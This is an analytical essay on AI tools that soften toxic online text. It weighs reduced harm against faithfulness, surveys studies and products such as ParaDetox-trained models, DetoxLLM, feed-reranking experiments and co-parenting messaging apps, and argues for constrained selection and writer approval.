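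Llama 3.1, a small model, rewrote the original message "some drunk moron will start another one soon" as "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". The model reader rated this rewrite less toxic than the polished version of another comment, even though that comment had originally been much milder.

Across all the comments in the toxicity test, the reader kept only 42% of its original ability to rank writers by toxicity after Llama polished the text. To test whether training on polite language would help, Chen and Chen trained a new reader on polished messages. It recovered only 39% of the lost ability. The rest of the loss remained because polishing had made hostile and harmless messages so similar that there was little difference left to detect.

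The loss depended on how much the model rewrote. Llama changed 36% of the tokens in a typical message, while Qwen3-14B changed 10% and preserved at least 94% of every signal the researchers measured. But lighter edits also leave more of the abuse in place.

Chen and Chen simulated a moderator ranking writers by apparent toxicity when half of them had used a model to polish their messages. The ranking identified 73% of the most hostile writers who had not used a model, but only 6% of those who had. A person might notice clues that the trained readers missed, particularly someone who knows the writer. The simulation still points to a real problem with author-side rewriting, which may spare recipients an insult but also remove a warning that the writer is hostile.

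Readers who know about the tool may stop trusting politeness. One person interviewed about the warning keyboard said that if the other person in an argument suddenly became very polite, she would suspect that the keyboard had caused the change and that the person was still angry. Another participant thought a rude message would seem worse if its sender had ignored a warning.

Experiments on ordinary messages support the first worry. As Chen and Chen summarise them, people who learned that a friend had used AI help with a message thought the friend had made less effort and were less satisfied with the friendship. Most recipients did not suspect that a personal message was machine-written, but when told, they judged the sender insincere. This complicates the good results in the gun-law chats, where partners felt more respected but might not have if each suggested sentence had been labelled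 as an AI suggestion. Whether a service should require the writer's approval or tell readers about the change depends on more than these reactions.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Indirect evidence suggests that seeing less hostility can affect how people feel about political opponents. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on X during the 2024 US election campaign. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds.

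A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, opposition to bipartisan cooperation and support for undemocratic practices. If a post had at least four, a browser extension moved it far down the feed for one group and left it in place for a comparison group. In a parallel experiment, the extension added such posts to people's feeds.

After a week, people who saw fewer of these posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than the comparison group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero. But people who saw more of the posts became 2.48 degrees colder, which makes a chance result less likely. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness, again on a 100-point scale.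 These emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Budak, Kamin and colleagues, 2026) also reports that reordering feeds reduced polarization in an experiment on Facebook, X and Reddit. More than 9,000 people kept the experiment's browser extension installed for at least a week.

Neither experiment tested softened posts. Moving a post down the feed hides both its claims and its tone, but a faithful rewrite keeps the claims visible. If people felt warmer because they no longer read calls for undemocratic practices, softening those calls might have no effect. If insults were the problem, softening might work about as well as moving the posts, and people could still read the arguments. Researchers could test this by showing one group the original posts, a second group softened versions, and a third group none of these posts.

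*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports that filtering changed what users saw but not how they behaved in two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours.

### When the softer version is a joke

The humorous style raises a concern that the feed experiments can't address. The psychologists Thomas Ford and Mark Ferguson argued in *Social Consequences of Disparagement Humor* (2004) that jokes that belittle a group can make discrimination seem more acceptable, mainly to people already prejudiced against that group. A joke signals that its subject needn't be taken seriously. People who accept this relax the standards by which they would normally criticise a prejudiced remark, and prejudiced people may then feel freer to act on their views.

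Their theory is about jokes that people tell, so it applies to rewriting only by analogy. It gives no reason to worry about a funny version of the bus complaint, which belittles no social group. But a funny version of the post about immigrant tenants might offend fewer readers than the word "filthy" does and still make it easier for a prejudiced landlord to turn immigrants away.

### Politer and more divided

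Political comments can become more civil while the opinions in them move further apart. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, a study of 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) report this pattern after ChatGPT launched on November 30, 2022. To allow for seasonal changes, they compared the months before and after the launch with the same months a year earlier.

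Comments by liberal-leaning users became more liberal and comments by conservative-leaning users more conservative, each by about 0.003 on a scale from −1 to 1. Wang and colleagues call this ideological shift substantial because most comments have similar scores, so a small change moves a comment past many others. Average toxicity, typically 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.002, a drop that a person reading the forum would be unlikely to notice.

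The researchers suggest that language models tend to agree politely with whatever they are replying to. On a forum where people mostly talk to their own side, this would strengthen existing opinions without adding insults. This explanation is plausible, but users were not randomly assigned to write with ChatGPT, and the researchers could not see who used it. They inferred its use from signs such as comment length and the output of an older detector of machine-written text.

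The detector looks unreliable for this purpose. It gave the average comment a 28.6% chance of being human, although about three-quarters of the period Wang and colleagues studied came before ChatGPT existed. They then labelled the 30% of comments with the lowest scores as AI-assisted, which must have included many that people wrote alone. They argue that random errors average out over millions of comments, but errors would not average out if the detector systematically mistook one kind of human writing for a machine's.

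The civility gains also appeared mainly among the most active users, who showed little sign of using ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues think that polite AI-assisted comments may have encouraged everyone else to be polite. People may instead have calmed down after the midterm elections on November 8, 2022, which had no equivalent in the comparison year. The election is a less likely explanation for the polarization than for the small fall in toxicity, because Wang and colleagues found no similar ideological shift when they tested earlier start dates.

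## Weighing reduced harm against a faithful text

Softening a post usually removes some of its content, so anyone who builds a rewriting tool has to decide how much loss is acceptable. An obvious method is to score each rewrite on low toxicity and on similarity to the original, then take a weighted sum. But the choice of weights can determine which rewrite wins. For 30 posts, Park compared edits confined to the harmful words with free rewrites of the whole sentence. The narrow edit won 86.7% of the time when only similarity counted, but 23.3% of the time when only the fall in toxicity counted.

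A weighted sum also lets very low toxicity make up for lost content. A rewrite that talks about the weather instead can still get a respectable score because it offends nobody. It is safer to make content a condition that a rewrite has to meet before anyone compares how harmful the candidates are:

choose the y in Y with the lowest H(y), subject to C(x, y) ≥ c

Here x is the original post and Y is the set of candidate rewrites. H(y) is the harm rewrite y would do, C(x, y) is how much of the content of x it keeps, and c is the lowest acceptable value of C. If no candidate reaches c, the tool should not present any of them as equivalent to the original.

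### Three versions of a complaint

Suppose a customer writes to a company, "Your idiot plumber flooded my kitchen and then lied to me about it," and a model produces three rewrites. The rewrites have scores from 0 to 1, which are invented for this example.

| Version | Harm | Content kept |
|---|---|---|
| A. "Your plumber flooded my kitchen and then lied to me about it." | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| B. "Your plumber flooded my kitchen and wasn't open with me about it." | 0.20 | 0.85 |
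| C. "I was disappointed with a recent plumbing visit." | 0.05 | 0.40 |

If c is 0.9, only version A qualifies. If c is 0.8, version B also qualifies, and the tool chooses it because it is less harmful, but the customer's accusation of lying is lost. At 0.4, the tool chooses version C, and the company can't tell from it that its plumber flooded a kitchen. At 0.97, no version qualifies, so the tool has to leave the message alone, ask the customer to reword it or refer it to a person.

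If low harm gets 80% of the weight and content gets 20%, the weighted sums are 0.75 for A, 0.81 for B and 0.84 for C, so the version with the least information ranks first. The threshold rule can also select C, but only if someone has already decided that a content score of 0.4 is enough.

The rule also needs a numerical limit on harm. For the post about immigrant tenants, the least harmful version that keeps the content still tells landlords to turn immigrants away. If even the least harmful qualifying rewrite exceeds the limit, better wording can't help, and a moderator has to decide whether the post should appear at all.

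A single content score can miss a reversed claim, so it would be stricter to check the claims, the target and the stance separately and require a rewrite to pass all three checks.

*AMEND* describes a system that works much like the threshold rule. It prompts a small model in three ways: to edit as little as possible, to keep the stance but make the tone civil, and to paraphrase more broadly. It rejects any result that scores below 0.72 for meaning or 0.70 for fluency, then ranks the rest by

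U = 0.55 × (1 − T) + 0.30 × S + 0.15 × F

where T is toxicity, S is preserved meaning and F is fluency. If every candidate fails, the system accepts none of them and marks the one closest to passing for repair.

On 100 ParaDetox sentences, this selection scored 0.589 on a joint measure, compared with 0.539 for the best of the three prompts alone. That doesn't show how much the thresholds contributed, because having three candidates would help on its own. The measure is also crude. It counts a rewrite as non-toxic if it contains no word from a list, and judges content by the words shared with a human rewrite. The same 4-billion-parameter model wrote the rewrites and produced the scores that the thresholds depend on, so its blind spots affect both.

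No single value of c is likely to suit every post. Park divided the 60 texts that people had judged into "strong" and "mild" ones. People preferred the free rewrite for 26 of the mild texts and the narrow edit for one. For the strong texts, they preferred the free rewrite for 13 and the narrow edit for 14. This is surprising, since severe abuse might be expected to need freer rewriting, but Park warns that nobody validated the two categories. When people chose a free rewrite, they most often said that the narrow edit had left too much harm. When they chose a narrow edit, they usually said that the free rewrite had changed too much.

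### Ranking many candidates

A threshold works best when there are many rewrites to choose from. *MetaDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (Bourbour Hosseinbeigi, Saeidi Kelishami and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition entry in which the language model DeepSeek wrote 15 versions of each toxic sentence, five each in mild, neutral and formal styles. The system ranked the versions in each style by their embedding similarity to the original and by a classifier's toxicity score. The team then submitted the best version in each style to the competition's scoring system and kept whichever scored highest for each sentence.

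Reranking raised the joint score for style, content and fluency from 0.681 to 0.742 on 100 English sentences. The score on the full English test was also 0.742, so the 0.681 and 0.742 may come from different sets of sentences. As with GemDetox, a website couldn't copy the last step, because it would have no human rewrites to score against. Across the nine languages with human-written training pairs, the entry averaged 0.685, only slightly above the 0.675 of a trained baseline model.

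Ranking always produces a winner, even when all the candidates have changed the meaning. It also relies on scores that often don't drop when a fact is reversed. If one of the 15 versions of the deposit complaint says that the landlord returned the money, it may well rank first. Generating more candidates makes a good rewrite more likely, but also a bad one that scores well.

The bias against "you" can also distort a ranking. In one example from Yue and Vance, it would favour "Clearly, they ate lead paint chips as a child" over the same sentence with "you", although the version with "they" is just as insulting and is aimed at somebody else.

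*AEGIS* (2026) describes a loop, rather than a ranking, in which a model revises its rewrite up to three times, stopping once the text meets thresholds for both toxicity and fidelity to the original. This is closer to the constrained choice, but AEGIS measures fidelity with metrics such as BERTScore, so a rewrite that reverses a claim could still pass.

### Training a model to pursue both goals

*Text Detoxification* reports an attempt to build the balance into the model itself. The training gives each rewrite a reward:

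R = λ × NonToxic(o) + Sim(s, o)

Here s is the original sentence and o is the rewrite. NonToxic is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the rewrite is non-toxic, Sim is the embedding similarity, and λ sets the weight of the toxicity term.

The researchers began with about a fifth of the ParaDetox training pairs and discarded those with a similarity below 0.5, which left 2,011. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores instead of correct answers, so this stage needed no human rewrites. The model wrote four rewrites of each toxic sentence in the full training set. Training made rewrites that scored above the average of the four more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

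The table shows results on the 671 ParaDetox test sentences. Similarity and the joint score are out of 100.

| System | Non-toxic | Similarity | Fluent | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 95.5% | 77.3 | 88.2% | 65.4 |
| Model released with ParaDetox | 90.3% | 85.8 | 89.0% | 67.8 |
| DetoxLLM | 95.4% | 59.2 | 97.6% | 54.7 |
| Llama, five examples in the prompt | 66.3% | 58.6 | 96.7% | 37.5 |
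| Llama, trained on all the human pairs | 86.1% | 83.1 | 93.1% | 65.4 |
| Llama, trained with the joint reward | 96.0% | 82.4 | 88.4% | 69.6 |

The joint reward worked well by these measures. The model removed slightly more toxicity than people did and stayed closer to the originals, while DetoxLLM removed about as much but strayed much further. But the human rewrites had a low joint score, below that of the ParaDetox model, which learned from human rewrites, so a higher joint score doesn't necessarily mean a better rewrite.

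The prompted Llama was a weak baseline. It refused to rewrite 213 of the 671 sentences, and these refusals counted as failures. Its prompt also contained some poor examples. In one, a complaint that the Catholic Church was more welcoming to unrepentant sex offenders than to a married gay person became "The church is full of unrighteous people". Newer models would probably do better with better examples.

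Raising λ from 1 to 5 increased the share of non-toxic rewrites from 92.9% to 96.0% and lowered similarity from 84.5 to 82.4. That loss is small for the gain, but most ParaDetox sentences need only a minor edit. On another dataset, the same model made only 71% of the sentences non-toxic.

Because the reward is a sum, a nearly empty rewrite can get a higher reward than a faithful one. With non-toxicity weighted by a λ of 5, a rewrite that scores 0.99 for non-toxicity and 0.20 for similarity gets a reward of 5.15, while one that scores 0.80 and 0.90 gets 4.90. The high average similarity suggests that the trained model seldom did this on the test sentences, although an average can hide individual failures. According to the paper, the model also handles implicit toxicity poorly. If the reward classifier can't detect a polite hateful claim, training doesn't reward the model for removing it.

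### Warning that the meaning has changed

A system can also show a doubtful rewrite with a warning. *DetoxLLM* (Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2024) deliberately trains its rewriter on texts that have no faithful clean version, so that it produces something harmless even for those. A paraphrase detector then warns the user if the rewrite doesn't match the original in meaning. The user still gets a softer text, but the system doesn't present it as equivalent.

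The detector classified 82.7% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 79.3% for the best detector trained on ordinary paraphrases. If the test contained equal numbers of matching and altered pairs, as another detector's scores suggest, this detector missed 15% to 20% of the altered ones.

Real posts are probably harder for a detector than this test. The matching pairs were human rewrites from ParaDetox, which usually change only a word or two, while the altered pairs came from Khondaker and colleagues' own model, which rewrites more freely. A detector could therefore do well by measuring how much of the wording had changed. Such a detector would miss a single deleted "never" and might flag a faithful rewrite that uses new words.

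The example they use to introduce the system shows how much meaning a rewrite can lose. A comment about the TSA, the US airport security agency, uses a swear word and a slur and calls the agency thieving. They present the comment as one that can be detoxified, but the rewrite calls the agency "incredibly frustrating and unprofessional" and drops the accusation of theft.

Khondaker and colleagues also had people rate rewrites of 200 texts. For the texts that could be detoxified, raters put 67.5% of DetoxLLM's rewrites in the top two of four grades, compared with 40.6% for the ParaDetox model. These systems are old now, but it is still a good idea to check meaning separately, preferably claim by claim.

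### Letting the writer decide

All these methods need someone to decide how much change is too much. In author-side rewriting, the writer decides by reading the suggested text, and can notice without a similarity score that it leaves out an accusation.

OurFamilyWizard, a messaging service for separated parents, offers this kind of tool. Its guide *How do I use Writing Assistant?* explains that its ToneMeter feature highlights hostile phrases in a draft. The parent can then ask for a rewrite in a considerate, casual, neutral, direct or professional tone. A button switches between the rewrite and the original draft, and the parent can edit the rewrite, request another or ignore it. The message goes to the other parent only when the writer clicks "Send", and the company tells users that they are responsible for what they send.

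These tones suit complaints better than Notepad's do. One is neutral, and "direct" at least lets an annoyed parent avoid sounding cheerful.

A similar service, AppClose, can check a message when the user taps "Send". According to AppClose's *How do I use Co-Parent Assist while messaging*, a user who gets a warning can edit the message, send it anyway or request a safer version. The tool shows a suggestion only if it can rewrite the message. This condition is sensible, but AppClose doesn't explain which messages fail it or whether the tool checks that the rewrite keeps the original meaning.

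WhatsApp, a much larger service, also offers tone rewriting. *Get the Tone of Your Message Right with Private Writing Help* (2025) describes a feature, off by default, that suggests professional, funny or supportive versions of a draft.

Author-side tools depend on the writer's cooperation. Participants in the chats about gun laws accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions, but a parent who wants to hurt a former partner can click "send the original message anyway". The service can still apply its normal rules to whatever the writer sends.

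### Letting the reader decide

Reader-side rewriting protects people even when the writer won't cooperate. In the browser extension that Rashed and Jahanbakhsh built, readers describe in their own words what they want to avoid, set how sensitive they are to it, and choose whether the filter lasts for a day, a week or indefinitely. They can click through from a changed post to the original. The extension lets readers avoid a subject without stopping others from discussing it, which is what one person they interviewed wanted.

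A filter that hides abuse can also hide a threat. BestInterest, another app for separated parents, rewrites hostile messages from the other parent before the user sees them. The other parent doesn't have to use the app or agree to the rewriting. On the podcast Breaking Free from Narcissistic Abuse, a speaker for the company described a message in which the other parent asks for the children at nine o'clock and threatens court action otherwise. The app passes on the time, removes the threat and indicates that the message contains more. The user can open the original later, perhaps with a therapist.

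An insult can reasonably wait, but a parent may need to call a lawyer about a threat of court action. The parent can't tell which it is from a general sign that there is more to read. The app could instead add a calm sentence such as "The message also mentions legal action," which would keep the information and spare the user the hostile wording.

Rashed and Jahanbakhsh point out that blocking can leave people unable to watch for threats. Softened messages avoid this problem only if the rewrite preserves the threat. Reader-side filters also change posts only for people who have installed them, so when a post insults someone, their colleagues and neighbours without a filter still see the insult.

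### Letting the platform decide

Platform-side rewriting reaches all readers, including those who have never heard of such filters. Hasan and colleagues call their proposal a "writing-assistance framework", although the writer doesn't approve the new wording. Readers see only the rewritten version and a notice, so they can't compare it with the original.

They justify this partly by describing the writer as an attacker who wants to cause distress. That may be fair for someone harassing a stranger, but filters also flag harmless posts and angry complaints, whose writers have a much stronger claim to be heard in their own words.

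A platform might also prefer criticism of itself or its advertisers to be mild. If it alone sets the threshold, users would find it hard to tell when the threshold is too low.

### Rewriting compared with removal

The best argument for rewriting is that it preserves criticism. If a moderator deletes the complaint about the missing bus, nobody learns that the bus failed to come. A good rewrite keeps the complaint but no longer calls the staff "idiots". *Text Detoxification* cites wrongly removed posts and distorted public debate as problems with current moderation. Lightly rewording a harmless post by mistake does less damage than deleting it. But people may never find out about a small change in a post's wording, whereas they usually notice a deletion and can appeal.

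Deletion attributes nothing to the writer, while a softened version can misrepresent what they said. If a critic blames a minister for wrecking the health service, and the platform publishes "The health service is facing difficulties" under the critic's name, readers will think the critic wrote something much weaker. Hasan and colleagues' notice only partly solves this, because readers learn that the wording changed but not what the critic said. A link to the original solves more of the problem but puts the abuse one click away from its target. One of the people Rashed and Jahanbakhsh interviewed also worried that a visible change would draw readers' attention to what it hid.

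It is better for the platform to hold the post, show the writer the rewrite and publish it only if the writer agrees. Many abusive writers will refuse, but the platform can then remove or publish the original under its usual rules. Asking for approval takes some time, but it prevents the platform from attributing words to writers that they didn't accept.

It is less clear whether readers should know about a rewrite that the writer approved. According to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp introduces AI Writing Help*, WhatsApp does not tell recipients that the sender had help with a message. This seems acceptable when the sender has read the message and chosen to send it, much as people don't announce that a friend checked their letter. A label is more important when the recipient is judging the sender's character or deciding whether it is safe to meet them.

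Rewriting can also destroy evidence. Someone who reports harassment to the police or an employer may need the exact words, including any slurs or threats. Services that change messages after sending should therefore keep the original with its date, and let the recipient and any investigator see it. BestInterest is right to keep the original available, even if its summary leaves out too much.

Softening a draft is different, because an insult deleted before sending hasn't reached anyone. OurFamilyWizard doesn't save drafts or record whether a parent used Writing Assistant, which protects people who want to calm down before they reply. But parents can download their messages for a lawyer or for court, and a judge who reads a year of polite messages can't tell how much of the politeness came from the tool. This is probably acceptable, since the other parent did receive polite messages, but it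 makes the record weaker evidence of how the sender would behave without help.

Platforms should remove disguised hate instead of rewriting it. *Text Detoxification* warns that people could use detoxification systems to hide harmful intent from moderators, and recommends human oversight. A platform can reduce this risk by checking for hate before it rewrites a post, since a filter is more likely to recognise the tenant post while it still contains the word "filthy". This is harder when people use a rewriting tool before they post, because the platform never receives the explicit draft.

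Removing toxic text is an especially poor answer to the objection that softening it suppresses anger, because deleting an angry complaint suppresses the anger completely. An inspirational rewrite may be more pleasant to read, but people who have lost a deposit or been lied to often want others to know they are angry. A tool can treat anger as part of the content and remove only the abuse. "I'm furious that your plumber flooded my kitchen and lied to me about it" contains no insult and makes the customer's anger clear. Some readers will still find it unpleasant, but a platform that softens it further for them will make the complaint less accurate.
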